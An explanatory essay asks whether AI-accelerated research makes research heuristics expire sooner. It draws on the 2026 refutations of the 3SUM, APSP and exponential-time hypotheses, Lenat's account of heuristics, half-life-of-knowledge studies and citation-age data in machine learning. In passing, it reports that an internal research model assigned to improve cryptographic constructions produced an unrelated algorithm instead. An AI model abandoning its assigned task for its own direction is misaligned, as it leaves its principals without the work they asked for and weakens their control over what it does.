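# Whether research heuristics expire faster when AI speeds up a field

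## What research heuristics are and why faster progress might shorten their life

A research heuristic is a rule of thumb about which questions, methods or experiments are likely to produce useful results. Researchers learn these rules by watching projects succeed and fail. The rules make up a large part of research taste, which is the ability to choose good problems and experiments and to interpret their results. AI models can acquire something similar when developers train them on records of past research. In both cases the rules reflect the field's past, so they can become outdated as the field changes. AI systems now do a growing share of research, so some fields may change faster. Research heuristics might then stop working sooner, and the need to replace them might slow research.

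### Two conjectures that guided algorithm research

A recent case comes from theoretical computer science. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether some three of n given numbers add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the length of the shortest route between every two points of a network with n points. Textbook algorithms take about $n^2$ steps for 3SUM and $n^3$ for APSP, and decades of work had reduced these counts only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Researchers came to assume that nobody could lower either exponent by any fixed amount, however small, and called these assumptions the 3SUM hypothesis and the APSP hypothesis.

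The hypotheses guided research through reductions, which turn a fast algorithm for one problem into a fast algorithm for another. Specialists in fine-grained complexity, the branch of theory concerned with exact exponents, used reductions to link dozens of problems to 3SUM and APSP. Someone who wanted a faster way to compare two tree-shaped documents, for example, could find out that the problem was as hard as APSP, which was usually a good reason to work on something else.

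In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with an algorithm that solves 3SUM in about $n^{1.9992}$ steps and APSP in about $n^{2.9995}$. An internal research model at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had found the algorithm in a session of 16 million output tokens (word fragments) with no human input. The model's assignment was to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it developed the algorithm instead.

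The exponents barely moved, so the advice to use the quadratic method still holds for programmers. With a billion numbers, a factor of $n^{0.0008}$ saves less than 2% of the steps, and the new algorithm has constant factors that Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. For theorists the advice no longer holds at all, because reductions pass on any saving in the exponent, however slight. Every problem equivalent to 3SUM or APSP got a faster algorithm at once. Other problems are at least as hard as 3SUM but not known to be equivalent to it. For example, nobody has a better-than-quadratic way to tell whether three of n points in the plane lie on one line, but the old reason for thinking that none exists is gone.

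The reductions themselves survived. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that the connections between problems "persist whether or not the problems turn out to be hard". Theorists built the reductions as evidence that speedups were impossible and can now use them to produce speedups.

The 3SUM hypothesis was already false in the 1990s, when researchers began to rely on it, because a mathematical statement does not become false over time. The methods needed to refute it had also existed for years. The algorithm adapts matrix methods from 1981 and 1982, and the reductions it needs date mostly from 2010 to 2020. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other matrix identities, without success. The heuristic reflected what human effort had achieved. Two years before the refutation, Bill Gasarch, who co-writes a blog on complexity theory, wrote down his reasons for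 believing the hypotheses. He published them after the refutation in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His main evidence was that many people had tried and failed. Those failures are a fair guide to what the next person will achieve, but a much weaker guide to what a different kind of searcher will. When a rule steers people away from a direction, they also produce fewer of the results that could show the rule is wrong.

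Researchers began revising the rule within weeks. Gasarch proposed new minimum exponents of 1.5 for 3SUM and 2.5 for APSP, and joked that they would last until an AI reached 1.499999. Alman and Vassilevska Williams suggested keeping the old hypotheses but restricting them to "combinatorial" algorithms, a loosely defined class that avoids algebraic tricks such as fast matrix multiplication. They also listed hypotheses that their result did not refute, and gave structural reasons why refuting those might require other techniques.

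Some of those hypotheses were soon refuted. One was the strong exponential time hypothesis, which concerns satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. It implies the weaker exponential time hypothesis, that solving this problem takes time exponential in the number of variables even for formulas with three terms per clause. Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI had refuted the weaker hypothesis, and therefore the stronger one, by the end of October. Anthropic gave its own refutation in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Fortnow added that the consequences theorists had drawn from the hypotheses may still be true, although they have lost their support.

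Then in mid-November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, disproved the k-number version of the 3SUM hypothesis for every odd k, a question the October paper had explicitly left open. Their method uses little more than subtraction and hashing, and they take no position on whether it counts as combinatorial. If it does, one of the proposed replacement heuristics was wrong when it was proposed.

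### Terms, with examples from training AI models

The same terms apply to AI research, where most of the later evidence comes from. A typical research heuristic in AI is "if a change to a model's design helps in several small training runs, try it in a large one". Research taste is the ability to pick the right three of twenty candidate changes when there is only enough computing power to test three, and then to tell a real gain from a lucky run. A learned judge is a model trained on past outcomes to predict which research ideas will succeed.

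A regime is a period during which roughly the same heuristics work in a field. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe what looks like a boundary between two regimes. AI progress long relied on internet data and demonstrations by human experts. More recent gains in mathematics and coding have come from models that generate their own attempts and learn from whether those attempts succeed. Drift is change over time in how productive different research directions are. In this example, collecting more web text became less productive relative to building tasks whose answers a computer can check. Drift can also happen slowly within a regime, as a good idea yields fewer new results.

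Outcome latency is the time between choosing a research direction and knowing whether it worked. Researchers may be able to settle a question in a day with a small training run. The largest runs can take three months or more, according to Alan Chan and colleagues, so testing an idea about what works at that scale takes at least as long. Outcome latency is different from the feedback rate, which is the number of usable outcomes that arrive per unit of time. A laboratory with a hundred three-month runs going in parallel would have a high feedback rate, but every outcome would still reflect a choice made three months earlier.

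The half-life of a set of heuristics is the time after which half of them no longer hold.

### Lenat's account of why heuristics work

In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat asked where heuristics get their power. He had built two programs, AM and EURISKO, that used explicit rules of thumb to look for new concepts, and he could watch the rules succeed and fail. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1982) calls heuristics "compiled hindsight", meaning rules that would have brought us to our present state faster if we had had them earlier. Such rules are useful in the future only if it resembles the past, and most of his theory concerns that resemblance.

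He imagines a function, Appropriateness(Action, Situation), that measures how well an action suits a situation, though nobody can compute it. His central assumption is that the function is continuous in both variables and does not depend on time. An action that worked in one situation should then work in most very similar situations, and most very similar actions should work in the original one. Each heuristic helps within some range of situations and may do harm outside it. Drawing a diagram is an excellent way to guess whether a conjecture in plane geometry is true, but it misleads in real analysis, because the curve anyone draws will be smooth even when the conjecture doesn't require it to be.

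The assumption about time justifies memory. A rule that would have helped last year is worth keeping only if this year's world is much the same. Lenat does not believe that this always holds. He presents the theory as a metaphor that it is often useful to act on, and he warns that where conditions change very fast, the "mean useful lifetime" of a heuristic can be so short that nobody should depend on it. His examples are stock prices and the positions of molecules in a gas. From these he draws conditions that a domain must meet before heuristics can guide a search in it:

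- observability: people or programs can gather data on what works;
- continuity: the environment does not change abruptly;
- stability: continuous changes are slow enough for a heuristic to be useful before it expires.

In 1982 he thought observability was the tightest constraint, because a program could collect its own data in only a few fields. In molecular biology, for example, a program could propose experiments but not carry them out.

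Lenat's *The Nature of Heuristics* (1980), an earlier version of the 1982 paper, says that a new device, theory, technique, paradigm or observable phenomenon can change which rules are useful. Its example is planning a trip from San Francisco to Bern, for which a century of new transport had added many rules and revised many old ones. The 1982 paper describes the same process in a research programme. As new concepts appear, laboratory techniques improve and old questions are answered, a fixed set of heuristics gradually produces fewer useful discoveries. In this account, heuristics expire because of discoveries, and time matters only because discoveries are made as it passes.

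### The argument, premise by premise

Lenat treats stability as a property of a domain. The worry is that AI could make a stable domain unstable by speeding up discovery.

1. People and models fit their research taste to past conditions.
2. AI compresses years of change in a field into months.
3. Fitted taste therefore expires sooner in calendar time.
4. Relearning taste takes fresh outcomes.
5. Fresh outcomes do not arrive faster in the same proportion.
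6. Automated research therefore goes more slowly than it would if taste kept its value.

Steps 3 and 6 are inferences, and the other four are claims about the world that could turn out false separately.

A temporal holdout, which tests a model on papers or results that appeared after its training period, gives the most direct evidence on whether research taste is tied to its period. If a model trained to judge research does as well on work from three years after its training data as on work from three months after, most of what it learned was not specific to the period. Alan Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems already predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. Models can therefore learn some taste, but this finding doesn't show how long that taste stays accurate.

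The claim about compression rests mainly on projection. The extreme case is a software intelligence explosion, a fast, self-reinforcing run of progress in which AI improves AI software on existing hardware. On one calculation by Alan Chan and colleagues, which assumes full automation, returns to research effort that stay at historical estimates, and no other bottleneck, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. But faster progress need not make heuristics expire sooner. Ten years' worth of improvement could come from one recipe that keeps working, and the heuristics that suit it would stay good throughout. Supporting the claim therefore requires evidence that the profitable research directions change faster, which a count of papers or a rising benchmark score cannot provide.

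The inference to a shorter life depends on which clock one uses. A half-life in calendar time counts months. A half-life in progress time counts results: how many new findings a field produces before half of its heuristics stop holding. If H is the half-life in results and v is the number of results per month, the calendar half-life is

$$T = \frac{H}{v}.$$

As a hypothetical example, if half of a field's heuristics fail after 1,200 results, their half-life is five years at 20 results a month and six months at 200. Each heuristic still guides the same amount of research. If a researcher's intuitions used to last years and now last months, the only change may be in v, the rate of results.

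H need not stay constant, though. It would rise if AI systems mostly produced small results within an existing regime, because each result would disturb the field's heuristics less. It would fall if they targeted the assumptions on which those heuristics rest, as happened with 3SUM. Lenat's account favours measuring a heuristic's life in progress time, and AM fits that account, since the program's yield fell as it defined more concepts. The events in complexity theory are harder to interpret. Assumptions that had lasted since the 1990s failed within a month of each other, which is abrupt in calendar time, but nobody has counted the results that came between, and hypotheses that survived the autumn went unreported. Separating the effects of progress and calendar time would require measuring the same set of heuristics against both.

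The 3SUM case suggests that a field can sometimes relearn its heuristics from very few outcomes. One refutation was enough for theorists to see a new direction, adapting standard algebraic algorithms to compute only the outputs someone needs. Timothy Chan and colleagues pursued that direction with a different algebraic tool and had new theorems in about six weeks. The proposals about what remains impossible have less support, because a claim that something cannot be done gains support only as attempts fail, which takes time. Testing this premise would mean measuring how many recent outcomes a person or a learned judge needs to recover lost accuracy, and whether general reasoning can replace some of them.

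Whether outcomes keep pace will depend on the field. In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof, so researchers can learn almost at once that an attempt succeeded, and feedback may speed up along with everything else. Alan Chan and colleagues also expect fast feedback in much of AI research, where agents can test a change and observe the result, but slower, noisier or more expensive feedback in fields such as biology. Within AI, long training runs are the exception. If research moved ten times faster and H stayed the same, a heuristic's half-life would fall from two years to about ten weeks, which is shorter than a three-month run. Developers might get round this by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, or by training more efficiently, but it is unclear how far either can go.

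The final step also assumes that research depends heavily on choosing well. When trying a direction takes few resources, a system can make up for outdated taste by trying more directions, and bad choices mostly waste computing power. Taste matters much more when each trial ties up a large part of a laboratory's hardware for months. The 3SUM algorithm is a single example of a direction that took few resources to try. It came out of a session with a different assignment, so no person had used research taste to pick the direction.

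## Measuring how fast knowledge goes out of date

Finding out whether research heuristics now expire sooner would require a way to measure how long they last. The nearest measurements are of how long facts last. Writers usually trace the idea of a half-life of knowledge to the economist Fritz Machlup, who wrote about it in 1962. People have since estimated half-lives for engineering degrees, medical findings and branches of psychology. Some of these estimates are based on counts, and others on experts' guesses.

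### Fitting a half-life

Researchers collect a set of claims with known publication dates, ask judges some years later which of them still hold, and fit a curve to the share that survives at each age. If claims fail at a constant rate, the share left after t years is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where h is the half-life. Rearranged, this gives $h = t / \log_2(1/S)$.

Kruchten (2008) made an informal estimate in *The Biological Half-Life of Software Engineering Ideas*, which he says he did for fun. He checked 50 items, including programming languages, operating systems and advertisers, in a few 1988 issues of a software magazine from his shelf. Perhaps three still mattered twenty years later. The surviving share is 3/50, or 0.06, and $\log_2(1/0.06)$ is about 4.06, so the half-life is 20/4.06, or 4.9 years. The estimate is not very sensitive to the count, since six survivors would have given 6.5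 years. A bigger weakness is that Kruchten did all the judging himself and had already guessed five years.

Most samples mix old and new claims. If a claim from 1995 still held in 2000, it lasted at least five years, but its full lifetime is unknown. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, uses these incomplete lifetimes. Suppose one of ten claims fails at age three, so 90% survive. Four others still hold but are less than nine years old, which leaves five under observation at age nine. If one of those five fails at that age, the survival estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The half-life is the age at which this estimate reaches 50%, whatever the shape of the curve.

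The shape matters because knowledge need not decay exponentially. The formula assumes that a claim is equally likely to fail next year whatever its age. A mixture of fragile and durable claims breaks that assumption. If a set is split equally between claims with a half-life of two years and claims with a half-life of twenty, half of the set is gone after about five years, but losing half of the remainder takes another fifteen. Claims can also fail together, as the hardness hypotheses in complexity theory did in the autumn of 2026. Failures may be rare at first because the trial that could overturn a claim takes years to run.

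### Where the engineering figures come from

The most often repeated figures are that an engineering degree had a half-life of about 35 years in 1930 and about 10 years in 1960. These figures trace back to unnamed experts, not to a measurement. A measured decline would be good evidence that knowledge expires sooner as technology speeds up.

Around 1963, Time magazine put the half-life of a new engineering graduate's knowledge at about ten years "by one estimate", and said that half of it would be obsolete in 1973. Jones (1966), in *The Dollars and Sense of Continuing Education*, wrote that "experts estimate" a half-life of no more than ten years, and cited no study. Kelly (1967), in *The In-Plant Training of Engineers in the United States*, evidently copied the estimate without updating it, since he repeated both the ten years and the date of 1973, when ten years from his own report would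 have been 1977. Foryst's 1971 newspaper article *Working world's obsolescence* gave a half-life of four to seven years for engineers who graduated in 1960, based on an engineering researcher's doctoral thesis.

The 35-year figure has even less support. Jones gives no estimate for 1930, and Foryst's article mentions 35 years only as the length of a career that a 1940s education could supposedly cover. Later figures have similarly weak sources. Smerdon cites "a group of experts" for half-lives of 7.5 years for mechanical engineers, 5 for electrical engineers and 2.5 for software engineers.

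These numbers show that engineers were worried, but the fall from 35 years to 10 isn't evidence of acceleration. Kriegel (1964), in *The Role of Engineering Extension as a Service to Industry*, dates the alarm to a 1961 article called "Education for Oblivion", which advised graduates to spend a tenth of their available time on new developments and another tenth on refreshing what they already knew.

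Jones's arithmetic is still useful because it converts a half-life into hours of study. He estimated that an engineering degree took 4,800 hours of work and that half of it would be lost in ten years, so he recommended 240 hours of study a year, or five hours in each of 48 weeks. Under the exponential formula that isn't quite enough, because newly learned material goes out of date too. Keeping all 4,800 hours current would take about 320 hours a year. With a half-life of five years, it would take about 620, nearly twice as much.

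### Two measurements in medicine

Medicine has better data. In *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002) selected 474 articles on cirrhosis and hepatitis from 1945 to 1999 and took one main conclusion from each. Six liver specialists, who did not know the date, authors, journal or method, marked each conclusion as still true, obsolete but not false, or false. In 2000 they considered 60% still true, 19% obsolete and 21% false. The conclusions had a half-life of 45 years.

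Clinical conclusions failed slowly for two decades and then faster, so their survival curve was not exponential. Poynard, Thabut and colleagues (2010) report in *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* that 85% of conclusions survived for 20 years and 52% for 40. A constant failure rate with the same half-life would give 73% and 54%. Clough (2002), in *Keeping up with medical 'truth'*, cites 26% survival at 50 years from the original analysis, where a constant rate would give 46%.

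That steep drop at the end may not be real. The original analysis counted every false or obsolete conclusion as having survived until 2000, regardless of when it failed. A claim from 1950 that was refuted in 1960 would have been recorded as lasting fifty years. This overstates survival and moves failures to late ages. After a critic pointed out the problem, Thierry Poynard's team estimated a year of failure for each rejected conclusion. Earlier failure dates should shorten the half-life, but the reported figure stayed at 45 years.

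The half-life is also doubtful because it depends on who is asked and how. When the team asked its specialists to revisit their verdicts in 2009, they changed only five of the 474. Three conclusions that had been true became false or obsolete, and two rejected ones became true again. With a constant failure rate and a half-life of 45 years, about 37 of the 285 true conclusions should have failed in those nine years. The field may have become more stable, but a simpler explanation is that the specialists were asked to change earlier verdicts only where necessary, and each change needed three votes out of five.

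In randomised trials, negative conclusions (for example, that a treatment does not help) also lasted longer than positive ones, with 68% surviving 50 years compared with 14%. If research heuristics behaved the same way, advice about what not to try would last longer than advice about what to try. The evidence is thin, though, because by 2000 only trials from 1950 or earlier had been in print for 50 years, and the team had found just four from the late 1940s, its earliest period. Negative conclusions may last because people stop testing treatments that seem not to work.

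Systematic reviews, which combine all the trials on a question, go out of date much sooner. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) followed 100 reviews from 1995 to 2005 and looked for new evidence important enough to justify an update. They counted a review as out of date if new trials changed the statistical significance of a main result, changed the size of an effect by at least half, or revealed new harms or important caveats. The median time until a review went out of date was 5.5 years.

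The results differed greatly depending on whether time was counted from publication or from the end of the literature search. Within a year of publication, 15% of the reviews had a signal, including 7% that already had one on the day they appeared. Within a year of the end of the search, only 4% did. The evidence keeps changing during the long time that reviews spend in preparation and peer review. Similarly, an AI model's knowledge starts to age when its training data end, not when its developer releases it.

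Reviews of cardiovascular topics produced signals that they needed updating at 2.7 times the rate of other reviews. No feature of a review predicted whether it would need updating within two years, so readers would have done better to watch for new trials than to rely on a fixed schedule.

Both half-lives are for medical findings, and one is eight times the other. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of failure. A new trial can show that an estimate in a review is noticeably wrong, while the review's conclusion that the drug works stays true for decades. Neither half-life shows whether findings expire faster than they used to. Testing that would require comparing claims from different decades at the same age, for example the shares of conclusions from the 1960s and the 1990s that still held after ten years.

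### Psychologists' forecasts and the growth of a field

*The Diminishing Durability of Knowledge in Professional Psychology* (Neimeyer, Taylor and Rozensky, 2012) reports a Delphi poll, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. The panel expected knowledge in professional psychology to go out of date faster, with its half-life falling from nearly nine years to just over seven within a decade. Estimates ranged from 19 years for psychoanalytic psychology to 3.3 for psychopharmacology, the study of how drugs affect the mind. Palo Alto University's *Do You Know What the Half-life of Knowledge in Forensic Psychology Is* gives 15.6 and 4.8 years for the same two specialties.

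These are opinions, and the definition limits what they could establish anyway. Neimeyer and colleagues define the half-life as the time in which someone who learns nothing new becomes roughly half as knowledgeable because new knowledge has developed. Ferdinand (1966), in *On the Obsolescence of Scientists and Engineers*, had expressed a similar idea as a formula:

$$\text{obsolescence} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{what the person knows}}{\text{what the field knows}}\right).$$

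A person can become more out of date by this measure even if everything they learned is still correct and useful, because the field grows. Kelly reports an estimate that scientific knowledge would double between 1960 and 1970. Someone who knew all of it in 1960 and then stopped learning would know half of it in 1970, so the doubling alone produces a half-life of ten years. A fast-growing specialty like psychopharmacology has a short half-life almost by definition. The poll therefore can't show that fast progress makes old knowledge wrong or useless.

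### False, superseded or unused

Even without this effect of growth, the studies mix three ways a claim can expire. Evidence may show that it is false. A better claim or method may replace it even though it is still true. Or people may stop using it, whether or not anything is wrong with it.

| Source | What it follows | What counts as expiry | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poynard and colleagues | Conclusions about liver disease | Specialists call it false or obsolete | 45 years |
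| Shojania and colleagues | Systematic reviews | New evidence changes a result or adds an important caveat | 5.5 years |
| Neimeyer and colleagues | A psychologist's knowledge | The field outgrows what the person knows | Just over 7 years (forecast) |
| Kruchten | Software ideas, products and companies | The item no longer matters | About 5 years |
| Jones | An engineering degree | Not defined | At most 10 years |

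The measured half-life depends heavily on whether obsolete conclusions count as failures. In the liver study, 98 of the 189 rejected conclusions were false and the other 91 were obsolete. Counting only the false ones would have roughly doubled the half-life, assuming constant failure rates.

Whether people still use an idea can be unrelated to whether it is true. Nobody refuted the programming language Ada, but Kruchten, who loved it, counts it as very marginal by 2008. Conversely, Tatsioni and Ioannidis (2007) found that some researchers kept defending 1993 claims that vitamin E greatly benefits the heart, even after large randomised trials contradicted them. The age of the references in scientific papers, a common measure of how fast a field moves, also measures use rather than truth.

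### What a study of heuristics would record

A research heuristic is advice, so none of these measures directly shows how long one stays useful. A heuristic works as long as research that follows it produces useful results more often than research that goes against it. It can stop working even if every fact behind it stays true. Suppose a drug works and the heuristic is to run more trials of it. Once enough trials have settled the question, researchers learn little from another one, even though the drug is still as effective.

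A heuristic can also last longer than the facts once cited for it, as the advice to programmers about 3SUM has. The vitamin E trials overturned a medical claim, but they strengthened the case for the rule that researchers should test promising associations in randomised trials before relying on them.

A direct study would start from heuristics that researchers had written down before the outcomes were known. For each one it would record:

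- the exact rule, its date and the conditions under which it is supposed to apply;
- every relevant project begun afterwards, including those that nobody published;
- whether the rule would have recommended the project, as judged by people who don't know how it turned out;
- the dates on which the project began and its outcome became known, and whether it succeeded by a standard fixed in advance;
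- how many results the field had produced by then, so that decay can be plotted against progress as well as calendar time;
- whether the facts behind the rule had been refuted, superseded or left alone.

Researchers can track a rule's advantage over time, $A(t) = p_{\text{rec}}(t) - p_{\text{rej}}(t)$, where the two terms are the success rates of recommended and rejected projects begun at time $t$. The rule has expired when $A$ falls to zero. Researchers could then estimate the half-life of a set of rules with the Kaplan–Meier method.

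If recommended projects succeed 20% of the time and rejected ones 10%, such a study would need about 200 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need a similar number for every period in which researchers checked the rule. Few people will have tried the rejected projects, and those who did may have had special reasons to expect success. To get a fair comparison, a funder or laboratory would have to pick some rejected projects at random and pay for them.

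## Reading citation ages in machine learning and other fields

A direct study of heuristics would be slow and expensive. Citation records already exist for millions of papers, so people usually judge how fast a field moves by the ages of the works its papers cite. In machine learning, those works have become much younger since 2013. Growth in a field can lower the age of cited works even if no paper loses its value, so this trend alone doesn't show that machine learning knowledge now expires sooner.

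### Measures that look back and measures that look forward

Reference age is the number of years between a paper and a work it cites. A 2020 paper that cites one work from 2010 and one from 2000 has a mean reference age of 15 years. A few very old references can raise the mean a lot, so researchers often report the median as well.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price called works from the last five years "current" and older ones "archival". Price's index is the share of references that are current. *Measuring Research Difficulty of Academic Papers* (2026) gives the example of a 2010 paper with 15 of its 20 references from the previous five years, which scores 75%. The index is easy to calculate, but it doesn't distinguish a six-year-old reference from a sixty-year-old one.

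Burton and Kebler applied the idea of a half-life to scientific literature in 1960. The version now in common use, the cited half-life, is the median age of a journal's articles cited by other papers in a given year. It helps librarians decide how long to keep old volumes. It depends partly on how many articles the journal published each year, since a journal that has just doubled its output has more recent articles to cite.

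All three measures start from the citing papers and show what share of the works they cite are old, whereas expiry concerns the chance that an old work gets cited. Ghaffari and Wilson (2023) argue in *A model for reference list length of scholarly articles* that much of the literature confuses the two. Suppose a field published 1,000 papers last year and 100 papers ten years ago, and authors now cite 1% of each group. They will cite ten recent papers and one old one. Only 9% of these references are to old papers, even though old and recent papers are equally likely to be cited.

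Forward-looking studies avoid this confusion by tracking how many citations the same papers receive each year. They take more work, and *Quantifying the Online Long-Term Interest in Research* (2022) notes that most studies look back for that reason.

### Younger references in machine learning

*Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) covers about 300,000 papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2013 and 2022. The papers come from 15 subject categories, eight in computer science, and their reference lists come from the database Semantic Scholar. Averaged over the four AI categories, mean reference age fell from above 12 years to below 7. It changed much less in most other categories, and rose in several.

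| Category | Mean reference age, 2013 | Mean reference age, 2022 | Submissions in 2022 as a multiple of 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 10.9 | 6.2 | 33 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 | 22 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 | 20 |
| Security and cryptography | 9.7 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Statistical methodology | 13.3 | 14.7 | 3.6 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 | 1.8 |
| Partial differential equations | 14.9 | 17.2 | 1.8 |
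| General AI | 17.6 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Particle physics phenomenology | 10.3 | 13.7 | 1.1 |

One unusual data point inflates the starting figure of 12. In the general AI category, mean reference age dropped from 17.6 years in 2013 to 12.2 in 2014, while submissions dropped from 1,383 to 663. A batch of old papers uploaded in 2013 would explain both drops. Without that category, the AI average fell from about 10.5 years to 6.6, still a large decline.

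Most of the decline came before 2020. Computer vision's figure was 5.9 years in both 2020 and 2022, and machine learning's barely changed. Growth in submissions to the four AI categories also slowed at about that time, from roughly 39% a year up to 2020 to 13% a year afterwards.

Nguyen and Eger also looked separately at "highly influential" references, which Semantic Scholar identifies partly by how often a paper mentions them. These were about 0.8 years younger than references in general and followed the same trend, so authors padding their introductions with recent papers can't fully explain the decline.

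### How growth makes references younger

Suppose a field's output grows at a constant rate g, so that its output a years ago was $e^{-ga}$ times its present output. Suppose also that an author's chance of citing any particular paper falls with the paper's age as $e^{-da}$. The number of references to works of age a is then proportional to the product of these terms, $e^{-(d+g)a}$. Dividing by the total gives the share of references at each age:

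$$f(a) = (d+g)\,e^{-(d+g)a}.$$

The mean reference age is $1/(d+g)$ and the median is $\ln 2/(d+g)$.

Reference ages depend only on the sum of the growth and decay rates, so you can't separate the two from reference ages alone. The mean reference age is ten years if output grows at a rate of 0.10 a year and papers never lose their appeal, but also if output is constant and papers lose their appeal at a rate of 0.10 a year. According to *Modeling the obsolescence of research literature in disciplinary journals* (2022), Maurice Line argued in 1970 that the half-life of a literature combines its obsolescence with its growth.

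If the mean reference age is 12 years, the rate at which papers lose their appeal (d) and the growth rate (g) add up to 1/12, or 0.083 per year. If it is 7 years, they add up to 1/7, or 0.143. Growth rising from 4% to 10% a year could account for this difference of 0.06, even if papers lost their appeal no faster than before. Leaving out the general AI category changes the difference only slightly, to 0.057.

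Submissions to the four AI categories grew much faster than that, at an average rate of about 0.28 a year. With g at 0.28, the formula predicts too large an effect. It limits mean reference age to at most about 3.5 years, but the actual mean in 2022 was 6.7 years.

Part of the gap arises because the formula describes a field that has long grown at a constant rate, whereas in 2013 most of the literature that AI researchers could cite came from years of slower growth. If growth before 2013 was 4% a year, a mean reference age of 12.2 years implies a d of about 0.042. If d then stayed fixed while the literature grew at the rate of the AI categories, the mean reference age would fall to 5.5 to 6 years by 2022, depending on how the growth is spread over the period. So growth alone could have produced a larger decline than the one observed.

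It doesn't follow that growth did cause it. Submissions to arXiv overstate the growth of the literature because some researchers who already published elsewhere began posting their papers there. AI papers also cite slower-growing fields. In two rows of the table, growth within a category is a poor predictor of the change in reference age. References in statistical methodology got older while submissions more than tripled, and general AI had the largest fall in reference age despite growing little itself. General AI papers may mostly cite work from faster-growing neighboring categories, but that doesn't explain the result for statistical methodology.

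### The dispute over bias

Nguyen and Eger regard citing mostly recent papers as a natural response to a field's fast output. Submissions to the main language-processing conferences rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, so one recent year contains as much new work as several earlier ones. They see no reason to think language-processing researchers are especially biased against old work.

*Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) is less reassuring. It sampled 1% of the papers published from 1980 to 2023 in each of 20 fields, with a minimum of 30,000 per field, from OpenAlex, a database of about 240 million papers. It also analysed language processing and machine learning separately. In many fields, citations of older work peaked between 2015 and 2019 and then declined. The fall from the peak was 12.8% in language processing and 5.5% in machine learning, compared with an average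 of 2.2% across the 20 fields. Over the whole period, language processing had the youngest references, with a mean age of 9.4 years, although its differences from medicine and engineering were within the margin of error.

The two studies differ on both the size and the cause of the change. In arXiv papers on language processing, mean reference age fell by 44%. OpenAlex covers a far wider range of publications, and arXiv papers are probably closer to the research front.

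Wahle and colleagues correct for growth by dividing mean reference age by log(V + 1), where V is the number of papers in that year. The decline remains, so they conclude that growth does not directly drive it. This correction doesn't work, because reference age depends on how fast the literature is growing, not on its size. If a field grew by 10% every year, its mean reference age would stay constant, but its adjusted age would keep falling as V rose. Dividing by a rising number can only make a decline look larger. Yet the decline they report for language processing is smaller after the adjustment, at 10.4%, so either the number of papers in their data fell or the two series peaked in different years.

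Their better argument is that many fields have grown, but their reference ages have not moved together. Reviewers may have started to expect recent references, and preprints let authors cite a result months before a journal publishes it. Funding could matter too. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) studied about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences and found that industry-funded papers cite more recent work than papers without funding. The industry-funded share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, so the average reference age could have shifted a little even if no group of authors changed its habits.

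We can call any of this a bias only if we know what reference age to expect when authors choose their citations well. Nguyen and Eger ask for a statistical model that would supply this baseline. Without a separate estimate of d for each field, we can't tell from their data whether papers are losing their value faster.

### Fields whose references got older

In most of science, by contrast, the share of citations going to older work rose before 2013. Verstak, Acharya and colleagues (2014), in *On the Shoulders of Giants*, analysed citations in Google Scholar and found that 36% of those made in 2013 went to work at least ten years old, up from about 28% in 1990. In computer science the share rose from about 20% to 28%. Annual output of papers nearly tripled over the same period, but Verstak and colleagues think that digitised archives and better search engines outweighed that growth.

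*Cited Half-Life of the Journal Literature* (Davis and Cochran, 2015) found a similar trend in 13,455 journals between 1997 and 2013. The mean cited half-life was 6.5 years and rose by 0.13 years annually. For artificial intelligence journals, it was 6.9 years and rose by 0.10 years annually. AI papers were therefore citing increasingly old work until shortly before deep learning became dominant and the trend reversed.

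Search engines can't be the whole explanation, because the rise began before they existed. In *Long-term variations in the aging of scientific literature*, Larivière, Archambault and Gingras (2007) traced reference ages from 1900 to 2004. In the natural sciences and engineering, the median age rose from about 4.5 years in 1955 to more than 7 in 2004, mostly after 1970. They attribute the rise to slower growth in the number of papers.

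The world wars support that explanation. Scientists published fewer papers during both wars, and reference ages rose in medicine and in the natural sciences. This was probably because authors had less new work to cite, since old findings are unlikely to have become more reliable. A surge in output could likewise make references younger without any change in how long knowledge lasts.

Larivière and colleagues also found that faster publication affects the age of references. In astronomy and astrophysics, references had been getting older for two decades and began getting younger in 1991, the year arXiv opened. Faster publication could also explain some of the recent decline in citation ages in machine learning.

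Average citation ages can hide changes at the two ends of the range that offset each other. In *The Memory of Science*, Pan, Petersen and colleagues (2016) examined 837 million references from 1965 to 2012. In the natural sciences, the share of references to work less than about six years old shrank, as did the share to work more than about fifty years old, while the share to work between those ages grew. A falling Price's index would have shown only the decline in references to recent work.

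### Following papers forward

Growth has much less effect on forward-looking measures. When a field doubles its output and reference lists stay the same length, twice as many papers could cite a given old paper, but each has twice as much literature to choose from. The two effects cancel, so a paper's yearly citations fall at the rate d. If reference lists get longer, as they have in most fields, citations fall more slowly. *Back to the past* (2016) reports a proof by Leo Egghe that growth speeds up apparent obsolescence in backward-looking studies and slows it in forward-looking ones.

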